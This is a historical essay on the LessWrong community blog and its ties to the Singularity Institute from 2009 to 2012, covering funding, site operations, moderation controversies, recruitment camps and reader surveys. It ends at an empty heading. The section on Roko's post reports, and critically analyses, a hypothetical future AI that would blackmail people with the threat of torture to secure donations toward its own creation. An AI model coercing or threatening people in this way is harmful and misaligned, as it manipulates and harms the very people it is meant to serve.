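# LessWrong under the Singularity Institute, 2009 to 2012

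## How LessWrong was set up, run and paid for

LessWrong is a community blog about rationality, which its members understood as the skill of forming accurate beliefs and acting effectively on one's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and essayist, launched it in early 2009 with backing from his employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small California nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Readers could write posts, comment, and vote on posts and comments. Between 2009 and 2012, the Institute found staff and donors among the site's readers, temporarily restricted what they could write there about AI, and eventually shifted from building a following to doing research.

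### The Institute and its money

Yudkowsky co-founded the Institute in 2000. It worried most about the Singularity, which here mainly means the idea that an AI able to improve itself could quickly become far more intelligent than humans. It hoped for Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a highly capable AI whose goals are good for people.

The effort to teach people to reason came later. *History of Less Wrong*, a wiki page by Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, traces it to SL4, a mailing list of the early 2000s where Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI and grew frustrated with how his opponents thought. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, and failed. He then went largely quiet to work on AI directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. He planned to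 return to research once there was a culture that could keep producing researchers. Community members were still editing the page in 2021, and it may make the sequence of events look neater than it did at the time.

Jasen Murray and others from the Institute told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell in February 2011 that it had four full-time employees. Michael Vassar, who had become president around the time of LessWrong's launch, earned $60,000 a year, Yudkowsky $80,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Murray and two researchers got room and board plus $1,500 a month. Murray ran the Visiting Fellows programme, which brought people to live and work with the staff and cost about $15,000 a month. In total, the Institute spent around $500,000 a year. Its income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000,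 of which Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, gave $250,000, or between a third and a half.

Those were rough figures from an interview. Willey later sent Karnofsky the exact gross receipts for 2009, $631,794, and said that 2010 would be higher. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show revenue of $914,898 and expenses of $644,669 for 2010. In 2011 the Institute took in $946,356 and spent slightly more. Some of the gap between the interview figures and the filings is probably due to the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual public conference, whose fees and sponsorships went through the same accounts.

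A LessWrong reader with no tie to the Institute reviewed its older filings in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He found a handful of large donors instead of the broad base of small ones he had expected. In 2007, Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra gave a total of $323,000. He also found that the Institute had reported a contractor's theft of $118,803 in 2009. The theft equalled nearly a fifth of that year's receipts, and the Institute had less than a year's spending in reserve.

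### From Overcoming Bias to a community site

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences there, a long series of essays on reasoning that also covered quantum mechanics and the theory of AI. Some readers preferred the posts on physics and AI. When Yudkowsky announced the new site, one of them asked whether he would keep writing about those subjects, since those were the posts that had changed the reader's thinking.

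Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the registration of the lesswrong.com domain to 10 December 2008. On 27 January 2009 Yudkowsky set out the plan for the site. Programmers would build it from the source code of Reddit, the link-sharing site where users vote submissions up and down, but users would be able to write whole posts as well as submit links. Every post would appear on LessWrong, where users would vote on it. The chief editors would then "promote" the posts they approved of to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as LessWrong's front page. Because Google disliked duplicate pages, a promoted post would move from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias along with its comments.

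LessWrong would thread replies under the comments they answered, let readers vote on them, and remove the old limit of 50 comments per page. Yudkowsky also wanted people to be able to comment without registering, which he thought was important for attracting newcomers, but Reddit's code did not support this and he warned that the option might disappear for a while. Later, a user who could not log in had to open a second account to report the problem.

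Yudkowsky wrote that if readers did not produce good posts, he, Hanson and "Nick" might split Overcoming Bias off again. (Nick is almost certainly Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had contributed to Overcoming Bias from early on.) One commenter thought this was the likely outcome, because hardly anyone except Hanson and Yudkowsky was sending in main posts, and a person willing to write good ones regularly would rather start their own blog. Others expected voting to lower the quality. Yudkowsky said that Hacker News, a programmers' forum with a similar system, seemed to be doing fine.

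He had guessed that one to two weeks of work remained, but it took about a month. A beta version opened on 26 February, according to Rice's timeline, with posting limited to administrators while everyone else tried out registration and threaded comments. Yudkowsky wrote that day that he, Hanson and Nick had revised some of their plans for how the two sites would relate, but he did not say what had changed. Ordinary users could post from 5 March, and a wiki followed a week later.

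Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, as Deku-shrub and colleagues put it, instead of serving as a front page. Yudkowsky's old posts were moved to LessWrong to give it its first stock of reading. Posts could still be promoted, but they now went to LessWrong's own front page. Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known writer, therefore had a site where he no longer shared top billing with Hanson, who had spent the last weeks of 2008 publicly arguing against him about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Any link between that disagreement and the change of plan is a guess that nothing in the announcements supports.

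LessWrong's About page lists the voting rules in their later form. Each vote on a post in the main section changed its author's score, or karma, by ten points, and each vote on a comment changed it by one. Posting to the main section required 20 karma points. Posting to the discussion area, which the site added later for less substantial topics, required only two. Nobody could cast more downvotes than four times their own karma, so a newcomer who had written nothing could not downvote. The software collapsed comments whose score fell to minus three. Readers did much of the sorting through their votes, but editors still chose the front-page posts.

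### Tricycle's part in running the site

Tricycle Developments, later TrikeApps, a software company with roots in Melbourne, did the programming. Its founder, Matthew Fallshaw, says it launched and hosted the original site. Wesley Moore, the developer who adapted Reddit's source code for the site, had joined the company in January 2009 and started on LessWrong straight away. In *My First New Site is Live* (2009), he describes the job as turning that code into "a kind of community blogging platform with voting and karma". Apart from personal projects, it was the first site he had worked on from start to finish. It was also his first project in Python, the language Reddit was written in, and his first open-source project of any size.

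An early post invited bug reports and requests, and Moore found it "inundated" with both. Drafts appeared in public lists, and one author left an article unpublished for three hours, thinking it was already out. Negative karma appeared as a huge positive number because the program stored only positive 32-bit numbers. One user whose suggestion had received only downvotes saw a score of 4,294,967,293 instead of minus three. Another request was for separate votes on a comment's quality and on agreement with it, because people were already voting down whatever they disagreed with.

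Tricycle put the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, where anyone could read it and offer changes, but contributing took some persistence. One user wanted to display all of a person's writing on a single page, but he could not understand the LessWrong code and found no documentation, so he built his own tool. Another, known as Morendil, wrote an "anti-kibitzer", which hides the names and scores on comments so that neither affects how readers judge them. Tricycle put a rough version live in June 2010 as a side effect of other work, and Morendil apologised for its quality. He had a better version ready but could not tell users when they would get it, because only Tricycle could install it on the live server and he had not yet found a good way to coordinate with the company. Tricycle installed it soon afterwards, with a small change to how the setting worked.

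In early May 2010 the site kept going down for up to a minute at a time, because the program that served its pages hung whenever the server was reading or writing a lot of data. Tricycle had worked around this with a script that restarted the program. Its staff suspected a fault in the physical machine, which belonged to the hosting firm Slicehost. Slicehost could not confirm this, but Tricycle asked it to move the site to another machine. Tricycle made the request at the end of its working day, and none of its staff stayed to monitor the move.

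The site came up normally after the move but soon became unstable. Tricycle's monitoring software failed to raise the alarm. A second system, used only to check the first, detected the problem and emailed the system administrator, who was having a meal and not reading his email. LessWrong stayed unstable into the next morning, and the new machine was no faster than the old one. On 17 May Tricycle moved the site from Slicehost to Amazon's servers, where it ran much better.

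The move also broke registration. The new server lacked software that the sign-up form needed for its captcha, the puzzle that blocks automated registrations. No new members could join, and Tricycle didn't know until a user reported the problem. This was less visible than the downtime but arguably worse for a site meant to bring in new people.

Tricycle itself told users all this, including the part about the meal. It changed the second alarm so that it would text two people and try to restart the first alarm. It also wrote a checklist for staff to go through by hand after each update, to prevent another broken sign-up form. The company said that it would normally have preferred automated tests, but that development on LessWrong was "not currently active enough to justify the investment". So a little over a year after the launch, hardly anyone was building new features, and the firm was keeping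 the site up as one job among others. On 2 June Tricycle admitted to further problems, and a week later it changed the hosting again so that a new server would start whenever the old fault came back.

### Who owned it and who paid

*The LessWrong Team*, by the site's present staff, says the domain is owned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the name the Singularity Institute took in early 2013. An undated wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI safety research, says MIRI also created the domain. The Institute therefore very probably held the domain from the start, though both statements come from later years and the known registration record for 2008 gives only a date. People at the time took the site to be the Institute's. *SIAI—An Examination* calls the Institute "the founders of Less Wrong", and the Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* lists LessWrong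 and the Summit among the programmes through which the Institute had built up its following.

The About page did not mention the Singularity Institute. It said LessWrong was "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University", which may be because Bostrom helped plan the site. There is no sign that Oxford paid for anything or ran the site from day to day. Editorial power lay with editors, whom the page did not name. Yudkowsky was an editor on both blogs when LessWrong began. The rule against discussing the Singularity on the site until the end of April 2009 came from the editors, not from a vote.

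The money is harder to trace, and the only cost with a figure is Yudkowsky's writing. In its tax return for 2009, the Institute listed his completion of the Sequences as an accomplishment, alongside the Summit and the Visiting Fellows, and reported a cost of $83,934 for it. When a reader took this for a bonus, Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his normal salary. The Institute was in effect paying a full-time author, who for part of 2009 published much of his work on LessWrong.

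There is no such figure for the software and servers. The Institute did not list the site separately in its filings, and a payment to Tricycle could be included under contracts or general running costs. Any such payment cannot have been very large, because the four salaries and the fellows' programme that the staff described to Karnofsky add up to about $406,000 a year, leaving less than $100,000 of the estimated budget for everything else. The Institute also seems to have had no programmer of its own to spare, since the 2010 figures at ProPublica show no wages for anyone other than executives.

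Tricycle may have done some of the work cheaply or for free. Fallshaw was close enough to the Institute to be listed as an unpaid director in MIRI's filing for 2014, and his company later hosted other sites for the same circle of people. A LessWrong Wiki page from about 2017 lists MIRI as providing financial support and Trike as providing hosting, but the site had changed hands in other ways by then, so the page is poor evidence for 2010. No invoice, contract or acknowledgement of donated work from the earlier years has been found, and how much the Institute spent on building and running LessWrong is unknown.

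## The 2009 ban on AI topics and the 2010 deletion of a post

### Rationalists first, recruits second

In February 2009, while Tricycle was still working on LessWrong, Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias that he had spent years trying to start a movement directly around the Singularity and that it "just wasn't getting traction". He now planned to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them. He called this one of the simpler of his many ulterior motives for writing on the two blogs.

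Most of the post is about how to have such a motive without ruining the site. Yudkowsky thought an ulterior motive works only if you pursue the stated purpose for its own sake. He thought someone who writes about rationality to win people for a cause will write badly about rationality if they talk too much about the cause. So he would have to care about the community itself and accept that many of its members would never join him. He admitted he had already got the balance wrong by filling Overcoming Bias with posts about AI for months, because he had been holding those ideas in for years.

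One commenter objected that you can only maximise one thing at a time, so any move towards the hidden aim must sacrifice some of the stated aim. Yudkowsky answered, in effect, that this is true of perfect reasoners, but that ordinary minds sometimes get less of what they want by pursuing it directly. His answer gives him a reason to keep quiet about AI most of the time, but does not settle what he should do when the two aims conflict.

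He also argued that hands-on work sustains enthusiasm, using the example of a lawyer who volunteers for an hour in a soup kitchen. The lawyer would do more good by working that hour and donating the pay, which could hire five people to serve soup. But serving soup keeps the lawyer involved and makes a real donation more likely later. Outsiders could do very little work of this kind for Friendly AI research. They could do plenty for a rationality movement, such as holding events, handing out flyers, or trying to get the study of human biases taught in schools.

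Yudkowsky believed that people who thought flyers helped both rationality and Friendly AI were less keen to hand them out than people who saw only the first benefit, though in theory they should have been keener. A Friendly AI first required a theory, which required theorists, who required steady funding and a following. Flyers could help with the funding and the following, but in his view they seemed too dull to people focused on the finished AI. He gave no figures or cases for this, and it seems to be a generalisation from his own years of trying.

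Yudkowsky also worried about readers' mental health. He thought some subjects, including quantum mechanics, consciousness and AI, drive people crazy even when there is truth behind them. He described the danger only briefly, but he acted on a similar worry 17 months later.

A reader who had arrived two months earlier for the AI posts begged Yudkowsky to bring them back. Another thought the Singularity movement already had too much traction. Yudkowsky replied that other versions of the idea had taken over the public's attention, and that the Institute might have to change its name at some point.

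### Two months without the Singularity

At Yudkowsky's request, LessWrong opened with a moratorium on discussing the Singularity and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of problems people can. According to the About page, the moratorium was meant "to prevent topic drift" while the site was getting established. It applied to ordinary users for about eight weeks, until the end of April.

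Users treated the ban partly as a joke. According to LessWrong's wiki, they often called the subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named", and occasionally used the name for the Institute too. They also enforced the ban themselves. When one user answered a poll about unusual beliefs with a list of disagreements about AI, another thanked him and said that the thread should stop there until May. The ban's limits were less clear, and somebody asked whether it covered puzzles about Omega, an imaginary, nearly perfect predictor used in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

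In the same discussion, a user proposed a sister site, built with the same software, where people could talk about AI. Salamon thought this was worth considering because it would preserve a separate rationalist community even after May. Users of the AI site could be expected to have read LessWrong, while LessWrong's users would not need to know about AI. Another user pointed out that people on LessWrong would then be unable to mention AI even where it was highly relevant, and suggested labelling posts about AI so that readers could hide them. LessWrong got such a site, the Alignment Forum, much later.

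AI returned to LessWrong gradually after the moratorium ended. The site's list for 1 to 8 May 2009 has 28 posts, and none of the titles mentions AI or the Singularity. Its list for 21 May to 15 June has 50 posts, of which about six concerned AI, the Singularity or related risks. One proposed rebuilding EURISKO, an early program that could modify its own rules of thumb. Another, on enhancing human intelligence as a protection against catastrophe, has 244 comments, the second-highest number on the list. Three of the six were by a user called Roko. Titles are a crude measure, since people could bring up AI in the comments on any post. Still, a new reader in June 2009 would have found a site mostly about reasoning, as Yudkowsky had wanted.

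### Room for other causes

Yudkowsky did not want Friendly AI to be the only cause on the site. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, an early LessWrong essay, he argued that all sorts of campaigns, such as those for atheism or the legalisation of marijuana, gain when people reason better. Each could teach a little general reasoning alongside its own message. A campaign would lose some of the people it taught to other causes, but it would gain people whom others had taught. The Institute would also lose some of its supporters this way, and he wrote that this was fine.

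The arrangement required supporters of each cause to be able to keep quiet about it, however important they thought it was. Arguments about which cause most deserved people's money belonged in a specialised subforum. If a group refused to tell its supporters about the other groups, the shared teaching material could stop mentioning that group.

Yudkowsky responded to the point that a dollar given to one cause can't go to another. He said that people don't budget for charity as if all their money came from one pot. They like to spread donations around, and hearing about one more cause may raise the total they give. He also passed on a remark by the incoming president of "a certain organization", almost certainly Vassar, that telling people the organisation was the best thing they could support had not worked well. According to the same remark, the X Prize Foundation, which runs competitions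 for inventors, had done far better by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do.

The other causes never really came to LessWrong. One reader later argued that the site had to separate from the Institute eventually, if not yet, and had told Salamon so at a meeting in London. This reader did not mind the posts about the Institute, which seemed to them similar to the banners on Wikipedia, but thought the site's stated aim of refining human rationality was strong enough to stand alone. Another user suggested getting other causes to recruit on the site instead, and wondered why they weren't there already. Many members had other interests, and Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that other causes were welcome, but the Institute was the only organised one. Someone then spoke in favour of Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia.

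The invitation was probably sincere, but the Institute had an advantage over other causes. It had Yudkowsky and his essays on the site from the first day, while a campaigner for drug reform would have started with no readers and no karma.

### Roko's post

By the summer of 2010 Roko was a prolific and respected LessWrong author and an intern at the Institute, according to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong. On 22 July he published a post about how giving to the Institute could strain donors' relationships. The next day he published another about what an AI might do to donors who did not give enough.

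He argued that a future AI with good goals might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival and had not given everything they could to reduce them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, and the AI would be more likely to come into being. The likeliest targets would be those who had already thought of this, so that merely reading the argument was supposedly dangerous. (Hence "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.)

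Roko was attacking coherent extrapolated volition, not appealing for money, according to *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's own later account. Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. Roko thought nobody should build such an AI if it would torture people for the greater good. When another user remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Institute's door, Roko said he was on the mob's side. He also suggested that donors could escape the threat cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to donate the winnings, because under one interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer was bound to win.

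The usual reply is that once an AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for what they did earlier. Roko relied on newer decision theories, including one of Yudkowsky's, in which two agents who can predict each other well enough may cooperate without any contact, even across time. Those theories make the usual reply less decisive, but they require each agent to know a great deal about how the other makes decisions, and no human knows that about an AI that nobody has built. The AI would also do best if people believed the threat and it never had to use resources to carry it out.

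Most commenters rejected the argument, according to LessWrong. RationalWiki describes commenters who complained that reading the post had put them in more danger. Both accounts could be true of different people in the same thread.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, and said that he was banning the post. Roko had written that someone at the Institute had had terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky wanted to spare others such nightmares and to avoid giving any distant AI a reason to go through with the blackmail, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to dwell on the idea knew enough to be at risk. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he deleted the post and all the comments within four hours. He left a notice saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that he would also ban any comments on the topic.

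Readers had known about the 2009 moratorium weeks before they could break it, and they knew which topics it covered, the reasons for it and when it would end. The 2010 ban came without warning and had no end date, and Yudkowsky could not describe what he was forbidding without spreading it. The moratorium had also restrained Yudkowsky himself and his own cause, whereas in 2010 he was deleting criticism of an AI design he had proposed. His comments at the time read like alarm, and there is no sign that he was trying to protect the Institute, but a user who had never seen the post could not be sure of that.

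Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He came back briefly some months later to say he wished he had never learned any of these ideas. A comment that appears to be his, in *Best career models for doing research?* (2010), describes five years of study, including time at the Institute and in Oxford, that had left him "seriously disappointed". He had been a keen LessWrong writer who went on to work with the Institute, the kind of recruit Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2009.

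### The argument over trust

The topic returned in December 2010 in that same thread, which had started as a request for career advice. One user had mentioned Roko's post in a comment and had asked for a chance to edit the comment if it went too far. He was puzzled that nobody replied, then found that a moderator had deleted it without telling him. Another user found it creepy that people did not know when they were being censored, though someone else doubted that the software was meant to work that way.

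David Gerard, a user who had handled the media for a charity, thought the damage went well beyond one post, because LessWrong had become a place where posts disappeared. He thought this was worse than breaking a rule, which can be explained, because people had lost an expectation they had taken for granted. He told the Institute's staff that restoring trust in the site was now their problem. A past donor asked for a public, consistent moderation policy and wanted to know why one person could delete posts if the blog belonged to the community. He also asked what the Institute would be willing to lie to its donors about.

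Someone at the Institute answered that they would not lie to donors about what their money was likely to achieve or how the Institute compared with similar organisations, and that they often advised donors to check this for themselves. The staff disliked these exchanges, and one of them complained of innuendo and wanted to get back to research and writing.

Some users thought the reaction was overblown. One, an American lawyer, said that censorship is serious when governments do it but much less so when a blog's owner does it, since people can publish elsewhere. But the Institute was asking people to believe that its work might decide the future of humanity. Another user pointed out that anyone who believed this had good reason to demand openness from the Institute, perhaps more than from a government.

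The most careful defence of the ban held that censorship is usually bad because the censor wants to hide something embarrassing or stop people from doing something, and that neither motive applied here. According to this defence, Roko's argument deserved no protection if it was false, and no informed person would want to read it if it was true. The first claim is the weak one, because people can learn from seeing why a false argument fails, and the ban covered the refutations too. The defenders also believed they could not give their full reasons without spreading the idea, and one of them admitted that this left an appeal to authority as the only way to persuade anyone.

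Others supported the deletion because the post had hurt people. A critic replied that religious readers might well find much of LessWrong deeply disturbing, and asked what sort of distress was enough to ban a topic. A user who had been arguing for restraint admitted he had no good answer, and nobody in the discussion could cite a written policy.

One opponent went much further, announcing in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, posted on 10 December 2010, that Yudkowsky had deleted another post and that, in return, the user had raised the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.0001%. According to RationalWiki, the user's method was to email right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting some harmful regulation passed. The user had threatened this seven weeks earlier and promised to do it again after every deletion. Other users condemned this, the post ended with a score of minus 75, and Yudkowsky did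 not give way.

The ban also made the idea famous. RationalWiki already had a page on LessWrong, created in May 2010 according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, and its editors added the story there. The page was the main source on the affair for several years, because LessWrong users could not correct it on their own site. RationalWiki's editors presented the argument as a reason to give money to the Institute's cause, and other outlets repeated this. In 2014 the web comic xkcd mentioned the basilisk and Slate ran an article on it. When Yudkowsky complained about RationalWiki's version that year, a user in *Todays xkcd* replied that he was in no position to complain because he had censored discussion on LessWrong for years.

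Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He said he had never thought the argument was correct, but had feared that someone might find a version that worked. He also said readers had nothing to gain from seeing it. He has called the deletion a huge mistake. In 2015, LessWrong published a wiki page setting out Roko's argument, and the user who announced it said the ban was no longer in effect. Moderators could still delete discussions of the argument if they thought them poor.

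## Recruiting staff and donors through the site

### The Visiting Fellows

In the summer of 2009, a few months after LessWrong opened, 15 of its users gathered in a house in Santa Clara, California, to work with the Institute. That December, Anna Salamon posted a call on the site for more people to come as Visiting Fellows. The Institute had started a summer intern programme in 2008, but LessWrong gave its staff a new way to recruit, by asking the many people on the site who had read Yudkowsky's essays.

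Most fellows got a room and food but no pay. In February 2011 staff told Karnofsky that the programme had served many purposes but was mostly a way to get interesting people to spend a few months with them. That winter's fellows were trying to model what would make an AI friendly. They were also revising updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong in 2009, and looking into ways of raising human intelligence. Some were thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, and what it implies about humanity's chances of settling other stars.

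The fellows produced some papers. The Institute's list of their papers and talks for 2009, reproduced in *SIAI—An Examination*, has nine entries. One paper was about arms control and the intelligence explosion, and another argued for a different way of forecasting AI. Four of the papers went to two conferences on computing and philosophy. The list includes more than the fellows' own work, though, since four other entries are talks by Salamon, Yudkowsky or the Institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel. It names only one author as a Visiting Fellow: Peter de Blanc, who wrote on whether expected utility converges for an idealised AI. By early 2011 he was a research fellow at the Institute, so at least one visitor had stayed on.

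The staff told Karnofsky that the programme, which cost about $15,000 a month, had "almost paid for itself" in donations, but they did not say who had given how much. At that rate it cost $180,000 a year, while the Institute's total income apart from Thiel's gift was somewhere between $250,000 and $450,000. If the claim is right, the fellows and the people they brought in gave roughly half of that income. This is possible if one or two of them were well off, or if the programme had cost less earlier on, but a remark in an interview is weak evidence for it.

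### The camps of 2011

The fellowship in that form ended in March 2011. For the summer, Jasen Murray replaced it with a much more ambitious program, announced in *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011). Participants would live together for ten weeks, and six days a week they would get up, meditate, cook, attend lectures and exercise as a group. They would practise betting at the right odds, learn to draw in order to notice details they had missed, and do "Rejection Therapy", which means making requests you know people will refuse. Murray planned to test the exercises against one another and keep the ones that worked. The Institute would pay for room, board and airfare, and applicants had to have read at least some of the Sequences.

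The Boot Camp hardly covered AI. The fellows had worked on the Institute's own problems, whereas the Boot Camp trained people who might work on those problems later.

Readers liked the idea but thought the programme was too long. One calculated that an army-style timetable would mean 660 hours of training, compared with about 42 class hours in an ordinary college course. He asked Murray how the time would be filled and suggested running a one-week programme first to find the problems. Another reader could not give up a summer's wages. A third asked whether participants could refuse particular exercises, because she had a firm policy of not doing things merely because a group expected it.

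A month later Salamon announced a one-week version in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), explaining that the full Boot Camp was too long for many people. It ran in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June, just before the Boot Camp, with 25 places. She said the Institute was paying because it wanted more capable, clear-thinking people, who might become researchers, give money or use their influence in other ways. She cited the fellows as evidence that such programs could be fruitful.

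The Boot Camp began in the second week of June and in the end lasted nine weeks. John Faben, a participant, started a blog about it. In *The first four days* (2011), he warned readers that he was writing on a Sunday about sessions from Wednesday to Friday, and that he had probably already edited his memories to fit the story in his head.

By August Yudkowsky was calling the mini-camp "highly successful", and a user named SilasBarta asked how he knew. According to another commenter, SilasBarta had to ask about three times before he got an answer. The organisers had surveyed the participants on things such as income, happiness and friendships, and planned to repeat the survey a year later. They would compare the results with those of a control group of applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not the last. A reader pointed out that this was barely a control group, since the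 organisers had picked the 25 people they most wanted, who might well have done better anyway. The organisers agreed that this was a weakness. They had considered choosing participants at random but decided against it for the first camp.

In the meantime they had testimonials. One participant wrote that he was earning more, had saved over $1,000 by negotiating, and had decided to finish school early. A former Visiting Fellow was more doubtful. He too had left the Institute feeling that the experience would change his life, but most of the effects had faded within months. He thought he was permanently somewhat happier, but that the main benefit had come from living among people who were serious about rationality and had ended when he left. When pressed, one of the organisers explained that "success" had meant something more like a successful party or conference, and that nobody was claiming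 to have created a new breed of rationalist.

All of this was about whether the camp had improved people's lives. Salamon had justified the expense by the researchers and donors the camp would produce, but there are no figures for either. Even a perfect follow-up survey of income and happiness would not have shown how many of the 25 went on to work on AI risk or fund work on it.

### Luke Muehlhauser

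The best-documented recruit is Luke Muehlhauser, who helped run the mini-camp. He had grown up as an evangelical Christian, lost his faith, and started a popular blog called Common Sense Atheism. In *My Own Story*, a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he writes that an interest in rationality led him to LessWrong in about mid-2010, when he was looking for articles on the psychology of reasoning. There he read a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued that a machine better than any human at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser writes that the paragraph ran him over "like a train" because it followed from things he already believed.

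Muehlhauser spent a week looking for counterarguments and a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. He started writing for LessWrong, applied to be a Visiting Fellow, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. In August 2011 Yudkowsky asked readers for money to hire Muehlhauser, who was the Institute's executive director by the end of the year. Muehlhauser thinks he rose so fast partly because the staff could see he was serious about admitting mistakes and changing his mind.

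Muehlhauser followed almost exactly the route Yudkowsky had described in February 2009. He came for the rationality, encountered the argument about AI, and was persuaded. The account is his own, written when he was running the Institute and wanted readers to take its arguments seriously. He raises the objection that he had lost one cosmic mission and might have been looking for another, and admits there is some truth in it.

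He writes that some readers of his blog, Common Sense Atheism, had thought the Singularity was kooky until he took it up, and then followed him to LessWrong. The user survey of late 2011 provides some support for this. Of the 134 people who named the blog that had sent them to the site, 18 named Common Sense Atheism, more than named any other.

Not every recruit stayed. Roko had taken much the same path from the site to the Institute, and left bitterly in 2010.

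### Asking readers for money

The Institute used LessWrong to announce matching drives, in which large donors promised to match what everyone else gave. In the Tallinn-Evans challenge, over the winter of 2010 to 2011, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and software entrepreneur Edwin Evans offered to match donations up to a total of $125,000. Staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, had found nobody, and was now a donor.

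A second drive with the same ceiling, in the summer of 2011, was going badly. It had raised $31,000 with a week left when Yudkowsky posted *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* (2011) ("lukeprog" was Muehlhauser's username). He wrote that the Institute "desperately" needed someone other than himself who could write about cognitive science for a wide audience, and he asked donors to put "Luke" in the comment field.

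One reader gave $10,000. Others gave $2,000 and $1,000, and a user called Rain pledged $1,000 a month. Another user said 50 such pledges would cover all of the Institute's spending. Someone replied that many of the site's graduate students didn't earn $1,000 a month. Users then discussed how to live cheaply enough to give, including one man's food budget of 100 Canadian dollars.

Yudkowsky also used his fiction to press readers to donate. He was writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long and very popular fan fiction in which Harry is a young scientist. He told its readers that the next chapter would appear on 30 August, or earlier if the drive reached $50,000. At least one donor who had meant to wait until the last day donated sooner because of this.

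The reader who wrote *SIAI—An Examination* had never donated to the Institute before 2011. He first pledged enough to send one person to the mini-camp, then went through eight years of the Institute's tax filings to decide whether to give more. He concluded that he should, once he had settled on a sum his wife would accept. He was already worried about existential risk, but he had approached the Institute through its training programmes.

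MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) gives a rough idea of how many large donors came through the site. In it, Muehlhauser reports on a survey of nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013. About 35 people answered, of whom 21 had first come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and another four through the Harry Potter story. One donor, whom MIRI quotes anonymously in *Donor Story #1* (2014), wrote that the decision to give had been "heavily dependent upon MIRI's relationship with LessWrong". This donor looked at MIRI's papers and checked some facts only after being persuaded on the site.

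About 60% of these larger donors came through Yudkowsky's blogging. Some must have started on Overcoming Bias before LessWrong existed, and the survey does not separate the two. It also counts donors rather than dollars. MIRI raised about $1.66 million that year, more than half of it from three men: Jed McCaleb ($525,000 in a cryptocurrency), Thiel ($250,000) and Tallinn ($100,000). Thiel had been giving since 2006, so LessWrong can't have brought him in. The site seems to have been good at recruiting donors who could give a few thousand dollars a year, but the Institute still depended on a few rich men.

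### What the readers thought about AI

Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, ran surveys of its users. His first, *Survey Results* (2009), had 166 respondents. Of the 114 with an opinion about the Singularity, three quarters preferred Yudkowsky's version of it to Hanson's. The median guess for its date was 2067. He published no result on which catastrophe people feared most, so there is no baseline for measuring later changes in that fear.

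The 2011 LessWrong survey had 1,090 participants. Alexander reported in *2011 Survey Results* (2011) that 16.5% picked unfriendly AI as the most likely great catastrophe, just behind an engineered pandemic at 17.8%. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) reported 1,195 responses, and AI had fallen to third place with 13.5%, behind engineered pandemics at 23% and environmental collapse at 14.5%.

These figures are low for a site that the Institute had founded partly to win people over to its view of AI. In 2011, 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, more than twice the share who put AI first. But the 2012 question asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100, and the median date respondents had given for the Singularity in 2011 was 2080. Someone could think AI was the most important problem and still expect a pandemic to come first.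 Also, hardly anyone outside LessWrong would have put AI on a list of such disasters in 2012.

One user analyzed 822 responses to the 2011 survey. He combined karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences people had read into a single measure of attachment to the site. The more attached people were, the more likely they were to name unfriendly AI, and the sooner they expected the Singularity. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether the site persuaded them or whether people who already worried about AI liked it better and stayed longer.

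Respondents to the 2012 survey reported giving an average of $309 a year to the Institute and CFAR, the rationality-training nonprofit that grew out of it, but at least three in four gave nothing. The 961 answers add up to about $297,000, spread as unevenly as if six people had given $50,000 each and the rest nothing. That is not surprising for a readership with a median income of $35,000, two fifths of whom were students. The Institute had more reason to look there for future researchers than for money, although only 39 of the respondents worked in AI.

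Alexander's survey was voluntary, so the results describe the people who answered and not LessWrong's readers in general. He acknowledged this, noting that some people very close to the community had not heard of the survey until he told them. By another user's count, 1,390 accounts had written at least ten comments, while only about 600 of the survey's respondents had ever commented. Keen members were probably more likely to answer, which would tend to overstate both concern about AI and donations, although some of Alexander's friends who had more or less built their lives around the community never filled it in.

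### A tactic or a distraction

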